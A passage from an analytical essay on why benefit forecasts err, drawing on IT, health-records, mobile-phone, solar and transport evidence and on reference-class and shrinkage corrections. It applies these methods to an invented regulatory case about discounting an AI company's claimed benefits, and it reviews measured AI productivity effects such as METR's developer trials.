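The largest study of such investments, *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* (Bloch, Blumberg and Laartz, 2012), used a McKinsey and University of Oxford database of more than 5,400 IT projects. It reported that large projects (those with initial budgets above $15 million) cost 45% more than planned on average and delivered 56% less value than predicted. Taken at face value, this gives an outcome ratio for benefits of 0.44, about as bad as that of bus rapid transit.

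But the average combines two very different groups. The benefit shortfall was 17% for software projects (an outcome ratio of 0.83) and 133% for the other IT projects. A shortfall above 100% is possible only if some projects had negative value, for instance because a failed system disrupted the business. Bloch and colleagues do not say how they measured value or how many of the projects had benefit figures.

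The published cost and benefit averages must describe different sets of projects or weight them differently. Costs overran by 66% for software, 43% for other projects and 45% overall, which implies that software accounts for less than a tenth of the cost average. Benefits fell short by 17% for software, 133% for other projects and 56% overall, which implies that software accounts for about two-thirds of the benefit average. It would be unwise to apply the 56% to a new software product when the same study gives 17% for software.

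McKinsey also has an interest in these numbers, because the article promotes the firm's own method for rescuing IT projects. Outsiders cannot easily check the numbers because the database behind them is proprietary. McKinsey later worked with Oxford Global Projects and found that government IT projects miss their targets more often than private ones, as described in *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*.

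According to Computer Weekly's *Costs of NPfIT significantly greater than benefits, says Department of Health*, a cancelled British programme to computerize the National Health Service had cost £7.3 billion and produced £3.7 billion of benefits. The Department of Health expected costs of £9.8 billion and benefits of £10.7 billion over the life of the systems. Dividing the benefits so far by the lifetime forecast gives a misleading ratio of 0.35, because the department expected around two-thirds of the benefits to arrive later. The £10.7 billion was also a new estimate, not the one on which the government had originally approved the programme.

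This does not vindicate the programme, because 98% of the benefits from three of its parts had yet to appear, and the National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* found very considerable uncertainty about whether the forecast benefits would ever arrive. If the benefits were counted again later, the ratio could be well above 0.35 or not much higher.

### The $81 billion from electronic health records

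The American forecast for health IT more closely resembles today's claims about AI because it covered a whole industry's adoption of a technology. In 2005, researchers at RAND estimated that electronic medical records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. The study was popular, and two of their RAND colleagues later wrote that it helped energize federal efforts to promote the technology.

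Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care*, started from published evidence about hospitals and practices that already used such systems. They scaled up the savings to the whole country, assuming that 90% of providers would adopt the technology within fifteen years. They projected efficiency savings of about $77 billion a year by the fifteenth year, with the largest share coming from shorter hospital stays. Fewer medication errors would save about another $4.5 billion.

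The researchers called the savings "potential", assuming that providers adopted compatible systems widely and used them well, and wrote that their estimates were "not predictions of what will happen". They also disclosed that when a study found that a system had no effect or a bad one, they generally attributed this to poor implementation, which pushed the estimate upwards. According to Health Imaging, five companies funded the work, including Cerner, which sold medical-record systems.

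The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of proposed laws for Congress, identified weaknesses in the forecast three years later, well before the results came in. In *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008), CBO objected that RAND had estimated the technology's potential effect instead of its likely one. For example, many doctors had little financial reason to avoid duplicate tests, because insurers would get the savings and doctors who ran the tests themselves would lose income by running fewer. CBO also criticized RAND for setting aside studies with unfavourable results.

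CBO also objected to RAND's baseline. RAND had compared a future of widespread adoption with the level of adoption in 2004, but more hospitals would have bought these systems even without a new law. Congress needed to know how much a law would add. RAND's researchers replied that their estimate was conservative because it left out benefits such as better health. CBO answered in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that obtaining some of those benefits would take much more than buying computers. It also pointed out that a separate RAND study had used a better baseline, comparing a subsidy programme with the adoption that would have happened anyway.

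The Center for Information Technology Leadership, another research group, had also estimated savings of about $80 billion. CBO considered neither estimate a suitable guide to what legislation would achieve, even though the two were similar.

RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013) reported that health information technology had not delivered the promised savings and that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion since the original study. In *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*, Kellermann and Jones (2013) found that the country had not met the conditions in the 2005 estimate. About 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic electronic system. Competing products could not exchange records, many doctors found them hard to use, and insurers still mostly paid for each service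 separately.

Nobody measured an outcome ratio for this forecast, so we can't assume it was zero. *In Second Look, Few Savings From Digital Health Records* (2013) reports that RAND's new analysis did not try to estimate the savings in dollars. They can't be worked out from the $800 billion rise in spending either, because the population was ageing and treatments were becoming more expensive. The full $81 billion would have been less than 3% of the $2.8 trillion that Americans were spending on health care by 2013, and it was not due yet. RAND had forecast savings of $21 billion in the fifth year and $59 billion in the tenth.

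The $81 billion was almost certainly much too high as a prediction for its date, though the size of the error is unknown. It is harder to fault as an estimate of potential. Kellermann and Jones blame the design and use of the systems, not their colleagues' analysis, and expect the benefits to follow once the country meets the conditions. But if every shortfall counts as evidence that people used the technology badly, no result can show that the original estimate was wrong. The same difficulty applies to McKinsey's $25.6 trillion for AI, which also assumes full use.

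### Mobile phones and solar power

Some forecasts of new technology were wrong in the opposite direction, and by much more. The most famous is that the United States would have only 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million, according to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, or about 121 times the forecast.

Other forecasts from the period were also too low. In early 1984, a marketing director at Telephone and Data Systems predicted just over two million cellular subscribers by the end of the century, which RCR Wireless, a trade publication, says seemed boastful at the time. The actual number was about 50 times the forecast. RCR Wireless' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN'T* (1999) reports that many early forecasters assumed only 1 or 2% of people would ever subscribe and expected fewer than a million customers by 1990. The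 industry passed a million in less than four years, by 1987.

Forecasters did not learn much from this. In 1993, when the country had more than 13 million subscribers, analysts joked about the early predictions and then forecast 25 million by 1997. By the beginning of 1999 there were more than 60 million.

Investors made a similar mistake. In the early 1980s a company could buy a cellular licence for about $4.50 per person living in the area it covered. In 1989 the entrepreneur Craig McCaw paid the equivalent of $350 per person for a company with licences in New York, Los Angeles and other large markets. A rise of that size suggests that buyers had seriously underestimated demand, even though the two prices cover different places and part of a licence's value comes from keeping competitors out.

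Projections also underestimated how quickly solar power would become cheaper. In 2022 Rupert Way of the University of Oxford and three colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from models of energy and climate policy. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, the cost after ten years would have been 77% of its starting level, but the actual cost was about 20% of that level. An analyst who relied on those projections would have greatly underestimated how much solar power people could afford to build, and so the benefits of supporting it.

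When a forecast is too low, delay looks less harmful than it is. In *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, Davis describes the significant delays before American mobile phone service began. An official who expected 900,000 eventual users would have seen little harm in waiting another year. But the factor of 121 exaggerates the mistake, because the forecast error was much smaller in the early years and, as in the invented case, a late start does much less harm if adoption soon catches up.

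### Which forecasts were too high, and which too low

Forecasts of a particular project's benefits usually came from people who wanted to build it, and they tended to be too high, whether because of honest optimism or a wish to win approval. The forecasts that greatly underestimated the benefits were about the spread or price of a whole technology over a decade or more. Those forecasters seem to have assumed that the product would change little. Early portable phones were the size of a large lunch bucket and cost $2,500, so it was not foolish to estimate that 1 or 2% of people would want one.

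A technology can also exceed expectations while individual products disappoint. According to RCR Wireless, that $2,500 phone "wasn't a big seller", even though mobile phones were about to spread faster than almost anyone had predicted. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an analysis of start-ups in many industries, which found that more than 80% missed their market-share targets. AI as a whole could therefore be worth more than is now forecast, even if most companies' forecasts for their own models are too high.

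Health IT fits the pattern less well, since it was a whole technology and its forecast was too high. This may be because the forecasts were of different quantities. The benefit of a technology is the number of users multiplied by the average benefit per user. The mobile phone forecasts were of the number of users, which turned out to be far higher than anyone expected. RAND's $81 billion forecast also depended on the benefit per user, and hospitals that bought electronic records often saved less than the forecast assumed. An AI forecast can be too low on users and too high on benefit per user, so rapid adoption alone does not confirm a large economic benefit.

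The company in the invented case is forecasting the value of its own product over two years, so its forecast resembles the project forecasts more than the mobile phone ones. If the regulator were considering a permanent licensing system for all AI models, the risk of underestimating a whole technology would deserve much more weight, because the rule would affect uses that nobody has thought of yet.

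### The trouble with famous examples

People remember the forecasts that were spectacularly wrong. They forget a prediction that a road would carry 20,000 cars a day when the count turned out to be 19,200, although that result would be typical of the 532 roads in the data. Anyone who gathers famous cases will therefore conclude that forecasts are usually far off, and can pick cases that err in either direction. A company that wants less regulation can cite mobile phones, where the forecast was too low, and its critics can cite electronic health records, where it was too high.

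Hindsight adds another bias in favour of new technology. Writers look up old forecasts for mobile phones and solar power because both became enormous, but few check what supporters promised for technologies that came to nothing. A fair test would start from a list of forecasts made in some past year, before anyone knew the results, and follow all of them. The solar study collected thousands of projections, but they all concern one technology and share many of the same assumptions, so they count for much less than thousands of independent tests.

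Famous stories also change as people repeat them. WatersTechnology attributes the figure of 900,000 to McKinsey, which it says advised AT&T in 1980 that mobile phones were not worth pursuing. Covell, in *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, traces it to projections that AT&T itself filed with the Federal Communications Commission. Both could be true if AT&T filed its consultants' number. The forecast supposedly led AT&T to abandon mobile phones, but in Covell's version it encouraged McCaw, who came across the filing in 1981. He applied for licences and used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend him money. AT&T later paid $11.5 billion for the business he built.

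The forecast may not have caused AT&T to give up its licences when the government broke up the company in 1984. Gregson (2001), in *Breaking Ma Bell*, describes the episode as "urban legend" and lists competing explanations. AT&T may have believed the low forecasts, given up the licences to strengthen its position elsewhere, or wanted to keep them but assumed it would not get permission.

The invented case shows why a single famous ratio is useless as a multiplier. Multiplying the $10.5 billion by the mobile phone ratio of 121 would put the cost of a six-month delay at about $1.3 trillion. The averages from larger samples put it much lower, at $10.1 billion if the company's forecast is as accurate as a typical road forecast, $8.7 billion if it is as accurate as the forecasts for software projects in the McKinsey data, and $6.9 billion if it is as accurate as a typical rail forecast.

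## Choosing and calculating the forecast discount

A regulator could use past outcome ratios to correct the company's $10.5 billion forecast in several ways, and the results differ by billions of dollars. To choose among them, an analyst needs to know why a forecast like this one is likely to be too high. The cause also determines whether a percentage cut is enough.

### Three causes of overestimation

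*Optimism bias* is unintentional. People planning their own project think in detail about how it will succeed and too little about how similar projects went. The usual remedy is to correct the forecast using the results of other people's completed projects.

*Strategic misrepresentation* is deliberate. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes interviews in which transport planners admitted to it. One planner had repeatedly raised the passenger forecast and lowered the cost forecast because a local politician wanted a federal grant. When the finished project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff for a big mistake.

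A percentage cut does little against deliberate exaggeration, because the forecaster can inflate the claim to offset it. If a company knows that the regulator will multiply its claim by 0.66, it can claim $15.9 billion and still have $10.5 billion counted. The remedy is to change the forecaster's incentives, for instance by making the company answer publicly for its earlier predictions.

The *selection effect* arises because people are more likely to choose options whose value they have overestimated, even when they are neither optimistic nor dishonest. To correct for it, an analyst has to ask how the company came to make the claim and what alternatives it rejected.

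### How unbiased forecasts disappoint

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest mistakes would make cost forecasts too high about as often as too low. In their data, 86% of transport projects cost more than forecast, so they reject honest error as the explanation and blame psychological and political bias.

The transport economics paper *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that completed projects can fall short of their forecasts even when forecasts are right on average. Suppose five possible projects would each bring benefits of $100 million, and the forecasts are $60, $80, $100, $120 and $140 million. The average forecast is correct, but a government that builds only projects with forecasts above $110 million will choose the last two. It expects an average of $130 million from them and gets $100 million. It never learns that two of the other forecasts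 were too low, because it doesn't build those projects.

If the government responds by raising the threshold to $130 million, it builds only the last project, and the gap between forecast and result grows from $30 million to $40 million. The gap grows because a project now needs a larger forecasting error in its favor to pass.

The general version of the argument needs few assumptions. Let *X* be a project's actual payoff and *Y* the forecast, and suppose that the error *Y* − *X* averages zero over all candidate projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that forecasts for the approved projects are too high on average whenever a higher forecast makes approval more likely. Politics can also affect the decision, as long as the forecast has some influence. They also prove that the approved projects are better on average than the full set of candidates, and that a higher threshold increases this advantage.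 So a stricter threshold can improve the choice of projects while making the forecasts look worse.

To see how large the effect could be, they simulated the choice among 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the official benefits and costs as true, added random errors to both, and picked the 100 projects with the highest resulting benefit-cost ratios. They repeated this 20 times at each level of error. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, meaning that a typical forecast missed by roughly 30%, the forecast benefits of the chosen projects were about 15% too high. At 0.5, they were about 30% too high. These overestimates correspond to outcome ratios of roughly 0.87 and 0.77, even though the simulated errors were unbiased.

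Tougher competition increased the overestimate, as predicted. In another run, Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list ten times over and selected only a tenth of the projects, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The benefit forecasts for the chosen projects were almost 30% too high. The overestimate was also larger when the projects were similar, because small errors could then change their ranking.

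The simulation shows that selection could produce a shortfall, but not how much of the real shortfall it explains. Eliasson and Fosgerau chose the error levels themselves, because no database records the outcomes of projects that nobody built. Selection could easily account for the 4% shortfall on roads. Rail forecasts were about 52% too high (an outcome ratio of 0.66), more than the simulation produced at its highest error level with 100 of the 461 projects chosen. The planners' confessions are direct evidence that some of the exaggeration was deliberate. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception happens, and say only that an average shortfall does not prove it.

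An AI company's claim has usually been selected from several as well. A company with several models in development will put more money behind the one with the highest forecast, and a lobbyist who has read five estimates may quote the largest. A regulator who sees a single claim should therefore ask how many others there were.

### Why a uniform correction still matters

Some governments correct forecasts by adding a standard percentage, called an *uplift*, to every cost estimate. The equivalent for benefits is a standard cut. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that applying the same correction to every project leaves the ranking unchanged, so a government that can afford 100 projects will pick the same 100 as before. The correction gives the government a better estimate of the total, but it improves the choice of projects only if different types get different percentages.

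A comparison between a benefit and a harm is different. Suppose two AI models have claimed benefits of $12 billion and $9 billion, and releasing either one early would add $7 billion of expected harm. Without a correction, both are worth releasing. If the analyst cuts both benefits by a third, they become $8 billion and $6 billion. The first model still ranks above the second, but the second no longer justifies its harm. The cut changes the decision because it applies to one side of the comparison. (The harm estimate may have errors of its own, which need a separate correction.)

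The regulator could get the same result by leaving the claims alone and requiring benefits of at least one and a half times the harm. But this would keep the exaggerated figures on the record, and a later reviewer would again find that results fell short of them. With either method, a company needs a higher claim to win approval. By Eliasson and Fosgerau's argument, that widens the average gap between claims and results among the approved models. A forecast discount based on approvals under a looser rule may therefore be too small, and the regulator should recalculate it as new results come in.

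Individual projects can also differ widely from the average. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish transport projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Cost estimates rose by an average of 28% between early and late planning, but by only about 7% between the final go-ahead and completion. Most projects changed little during planning while a minority became far more expensive, so an average uplift would have been too large for most projects and much too small for the rest.

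Eliasson's main criticism of uplifts is that they do not fix bad choices of project. Swedish governments rarely cancel a project once it is in the plan, even if its cost rises sharply, so the early estimate effectively decides whether the project goes ahead. This gives supporters a reason to make that estimate look good. He recommends keeping the decision open until somebody has properly investigated the costs and benefits.

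### Reference class forecasting

The most common way to calculate a correction is *reference class forecasting*. The analyst chooses a set of completed, comparable projects, collects their outcome ratios, and applies a suitable value from them to the new forecast. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people making plans pay too little attention to how similar plans turned out.

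British transport officials use it for costs. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) distinguishes an "inside view", which lists and prices the risks of a particular project, from an "outside view", which starts from the record of similar projects. It explains that the inside view cannot replace the outside view because whatever made the promoter's cost estimate too optimistic is likely to have affected the promoter's list of risks as well. The same problem arises when an AI company chooses its own low, central and high forecasts, because even the low one may be optimistic.

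The British percentage uplifts apply to investment costs and cannot simply be reversed to discount benefits. For the risk that too few people will use a new service, the guidance (which the Department for Transport has since updated) recommends testing how the result changes under different assumptions. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* asks for explicit adjustments to benefits, costs and timing, but provides standard percentages only for costs and timing. In Australia, the Transport and Infrastructure Council's *Australian Transport Assessment and Planning Guidelines* recommend testing lower benefits if there is evidence of optimism. An analyst who wants a percentage for the benefits of an AI model therefore has to build the reference class.

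After choosing the class, the analyst has to decide which value to take from it. Here is an invented class of ten projects, with their outcome ratios in order:

0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90, 1.95

The average is 0.66, but the median is 0.525, because one very successful project raises the average. Eight of the ten projects achieved at least 0.40. Multiplying a claim of $10.5 billion by these three values gives $6.9 billion, $5.5 billion and $4.2 billion.

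Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that the choice depends on how much risk the client will accept. For costs, the median suits a client who will accept a 50% chance of going over budget. A client with one very large project often prefers the 80th percentile, a budget that should be enough four times out of five. For benefits, the cautious choice is at the other end of the distribution, so the example uses 0.40. An organization with many projects can use the average, because good and bad surprises offset one another.

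A regulator comparing a benefit with a safety cost should normally use the benefit's expected value, because the safety cost is also an expected value. Using a pessimistic percentile for the benefit and an expected value for the harm would hide caution in the calculation. If the regulator wants to be cautious about large harms, it should apply that caution openly when it makes the comparison.

There is some evidence that reference classes improve cost forecasts. Eliasson cites a study which found that cost overruns fell after Britain introduced the method, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite several evaluations in which it predicted costs and completion times better than other methods. The method can still be wrong about a single project. Edinburgh's tram line cost more than an early reference class forecast that was meant to have an 80% chance of being enough. Flyvbjerg, who helped to develop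 that forecast, and his colleagues reply that one project in five should exceed such a figure, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates. The first point is correct, but it also means that a single success would not show that the method works. All this evidence concerns costs and schedules, so it only indirectly supports using reference classes for benefits.

### Choosing the class without choosing the answer

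The infrastructure record gives very different results for the invented case, depending on the class:

| Reference class | Outcome ratio | Forecast discount | Corrected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects, mostly roads | 0.94 | 6% | $9.9 billion |
| Rail | 0.66 | 34% | $6.9 billion |
| Bus rapid transit | 0.42 | 58% | $4.4 billion |

A company that wants to release its model immediately will prefer the first row, and its opponents will prefer the last. Each can point to real data and describe the choice as objective. To prevent this, the analyst should write down the criteria for a comparable project before looking at the ratios, then publish the results for the classes that nearly met them as well.

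The reference class should match the type of forecaster. *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) finds little sign of optimism in the banks' forecasts, in sharp contrast to earlier findings about national governments. A ratio based on the banks' forecasts would be too generous to a company promoting its own product. The project's stage also matters, as the Swedish cost estimates show. When Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy, updated the evidence behind the British uplifts, it extended the reference classes to cover estimates from earlier stages of a project's approval. The class should also be large enough that one odd result doesn't dominate it, which rules out the four bus systems.

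For the invented case, rail is the most reasonable of the three classes. Like the company's forecast, a rail forecast depends on how many people will change their habits to use a new service, and it often comes from someone who wants approval. The rail ratio is based on 74 projects. Road forecasts are easier because much of the traffic already exists. McKinsey's ratio of 0.83 for software comes from a more similar technology, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Choosing rail is a judgement, provisional until the analyst checks it against AI's measured effects.

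Multiplying $10.5 billion by 0.66 has the same effect as cutting the company's original forecast from $100 billion a year to $66 billion. It assumes that the previous model still supplies 40% of whatever the new one would deliver. If a measurement has already shown that the previous model is worth $7 billion over the period, the whole shortfall reduces the new model's advantage. The new model's $17.5 billion becomes $11.6 billion, and subtracting $7 billion leaves $4.6 billion. The rest of the invented case keeps the 40% assumption.

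### Shrinking a claim towards a prior estimate

Another method starts from what the analyst would have expected before hearing the claim. It comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The curse is the selection effect in its simplest form. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

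To prove this, let A be the chosen option and B the option that is truly best. A was chosen for having the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as B's, while its true value is no higher than B's. The error on A, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the error on B, which averages zero.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's calculations for equally good options. With three options, the average disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54 times. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler's original paper overstated this reduction because of a simulation error. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart,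 it put the disappointment at 0.22 standard deviations, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54.

The curse is weaker when forecasts share the same errors. If every forecast for a company's models relies on the same assumption about how fast customers will adopt AI, a mistake in that assumption raises or lowers all of them together, so picking the highest does not make the mistake worse. But the mistake remains, and comparing the forecasts will not reveal it.

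Smith and Winkler's solution is to treat the claim as a noisy measurement and combine it with a *prior*, the analyst's estimate before seeing the claim. If both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the formula is

estimate = prior mean + *w* × (claim − prior mean)

*w* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The prior variance measures how much the true values differ from one model to another, and the error variance measures how far claims of this kind usually are from the true value. The weight *w* is close to 1 if claims are accurate and close to 0 if they are mostly noise. Statisticians call the method *shrinkage* because it pulls an extreme claim back towards the prior mean.

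In the invented case, suppose that the analyst would have expected a delay like this one to cost $5 billion, with a standard deviation of $4 billion, and that such claims have errors with a standard deviation of $6 billion. The weight is 16 ÷ (16 + 36), or about 0.31, and the estimate is

5 + 0.31 × (10.5 − 5) = $6.7 billion

The result depends heavily on what the analyst puts in:

| Assumptions | Weight on the claim | Estimate |
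|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.31 | $6.7 billion |
| Claims more accurate (error deviation of $3 billion) | 0.64 | $8.5 billion |
| Claims less accurate (error deviation of $12 billion) | 0.10 | $5.6 billion |
| Lower prior mean ($2 billion) | 0.31 | $4.6 billion |
| Higher prior mean ($8 billion) | 0.31 | $8.8 billion |

With the original deviations, adding $1 billion to the prior mean raises the estimate by $0.69 billion, compared with $0.31 billion for adding the same amount to the claim. A company would therefore gain more by arguing for a higher prior mean than by inflating its forecast by the same amount. Shrinkage can also raise a low claim. If the company had claimed only $2 billion, the formula would raise the figure to about $4.1 billion.

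Unlike a uniform cut, shrinkage can change a ranking. Suppose, with the same prior, that one model has a well-tested use, a claimed benefit of $8 billion and an error standard deviation of $2 billion. Another has a speculative use, a claimed benefit of $12 billion and an error standard deviation of $8 billion. The claims get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the first estimate becomes $7.4 billion and the second $6.4 billion.

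The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, tested this on simulated charities. Half had well-grounded estimates and half had speculative ones with errors four times as large, but the two groups were equally effective on average. The charity with the highest estimate came from the speculative group 93% of the time, which was usually the wrong group. After shrinkage, the choice between the best-looking charity in each group was right about 75% of the time.

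A simulation's author knows the true values. Ben-Haim objects to the method because somebody has to supply the probability distributions. Companies that run online experiments can estimate them from earlier tests, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a version that lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. A regulator assessing a new kind of AI model has far fewer results to work from. The shape of the distributions also matters because, as titotal notes, the curse is worse if a few forecasts are wildly wrong and milder if a few options really are exceptional. The history of mobile phones suggests that some technologies are exceptional, and anyone using a formula based on the bell curve would have dismissed a correct forecast for mobile phones as noise.

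When nobody can defend a prior, Ben-Haim suggests asking how wrong the estimate could be before the result became unacceptable. For example, if a release needed at least $7 billion of benefit to be worthwhile, a claim of $10.5 billion would leave room for a shortfall of one third. The regulator then knows how accurate the claim has to be, but doesn't have a corrected forecast.

### One correction for each error

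The two methods give similar answers in the invented case, $6.9 billion and $6.7 billion. This agreement is not evidence that either is right, because the inputs to the shrinkage formula are also invented and a different prior would have made the answers diverge.

It would also be a mistake to apply one method after the other, because that corrects the same error twice. Cutting the claim to $6.9 billion and then shrinking it gives $5.6 billion, while shrinking it first and then multiplying by 0.66 gives $4.4 billion. The rail ratio already includes the selection effect, along with any optimism and dishonesty, because it comes from projects that governments had selected and built. For a similar reason, titotal warns against adding a correction for the optimizer's curse to GiveWell's deworming estimate. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, already multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes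 by 0.13 because the evidence rests largely on one experiment, and a lucky trial result is one of the causes of the curse.

An analyst can legitimately apply two corrections if they correct different errors. Reducing the company's $50 billion to $10.5 billion corrected what the number measured, while the forecast discount corrects the company's prediction of how valuable its model will be. But if the analyst had already replaced that prediction with a lower one from an independent forecaster, a discount based on promoters' forecasts would no longer apply in full.

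Shrinkage is the better method when a regulator has a solid record of similar models and must compare claims of very different quality. Here the prior would be little more than a guess, while the rail ratio at least comes from real projects. The invented case therefore uses a forecast discount of 34% and a corrected benefit of $6.9 billion.

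## What AI's measured effects say about the discount

The 34% forecast discount in the invented case comes from railways, so an analyst should check whether forecasts about AI have been more accurate than railway forecasts. Evidence about AI's progress can concern *capability* (what a model can do in a test), *adoption* (how many people use it, and for how much of their work) or *economic value* (how much better off people are because of that use). Capability can rise a lot while economic value barely changes. As Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, points out in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), an AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. The company in the invented case forecast economic value, so only measurements of economic value can show how accurate such forecasts are.

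### Forecasts for the whole economy

In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, and lift labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and equipment used, whereas labour productivity is output per hour of work.

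Acemoglu's method is to multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. If AI cuts the cost of 5% of the economy's work by a fifth, for example, the economy as a whole saves 1%. His own figures were

20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%

The first is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could help with, and the second is the share of those tasks that businesses could profitably hand over to AI within ten years. The 27% is the average saving on labour costs. Acemoglu multiplies by 53.5% because labour accounts for only about that much of the value of the work.

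The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with Acemoglu's and with those of Korinek and colleagues, whose three scenarios for 2030 appeared in September 2026.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
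|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

(Korinek and colleagues measure savings on a logarithmic scale. The table converts them to ordinary percentages, so their columns do not multiply out exactly.)

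None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than three times as large as Acemoglu's, but the inputs are multiplied together, so their result is about ten times his. Anyone who receives a forecast like this should ask for the inputs, which a reviewer can check one at a time.

Some of Acemoglu's inputs are outdated. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* traces the 20% to a 2023 study of which job tasks AI might affect, and the 23% to a 2024 study of computer vision. He used the economics of image recognition to predict how much work businesses would give to language models. Changing only the 23%, to Aghion and Bunel's 50%, would raise his estimate to 1.4%.

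The formula also covers only existing tasks that become cheaper. It leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more in the long run. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because laboratories still have to do physical work. They think this is probably a lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways better research could speed up automation.

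Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios, in which GDP in 2030 would be 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. GDP would rise by more than total factor productivity, partly because businesses would add equipment.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) is a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts for the medium run. When asked to suppose that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists still expected growth of only 3.5%. They gave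 such rapid progress a 14% chance.

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected the main predictions since 2023 and argued that economists disagree mostly because they expect AI capabilities to improve at different rates. In a survey by Karger and colleagues, however, most of the disagreement was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. If Karger and colleagues are right, better test scores will not settle how large the benefits are, and a regulator has to look at what happens when people use the technology.

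### Software developers

The clearest comparison between a forecast and a result comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%.

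Dividing the result by the forecast gives an outcome ratio of −0.79. No ordinary forecast discount could have corrected that, since even a 100% discount would only have cut the expected saving to zero. But the trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers also mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

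The real saving was probably larger, because the developers who depended most on AI were the least willing to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on the tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. This supports the view that the real saving was larger, because developers were holding back that kind of task.

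The returning developers' 18% is not far below the 24% the original group expected from the older tools. The original group's forecast may have been roughly right about the size of the gain but wrong about when it would arrive. An error of several months matters a great deal for a model that a successor will replace after two years.

People's own estimates of AI's benefits are much higher. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times (METR, 2026). One reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that matter little. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week but that the project didn't need.

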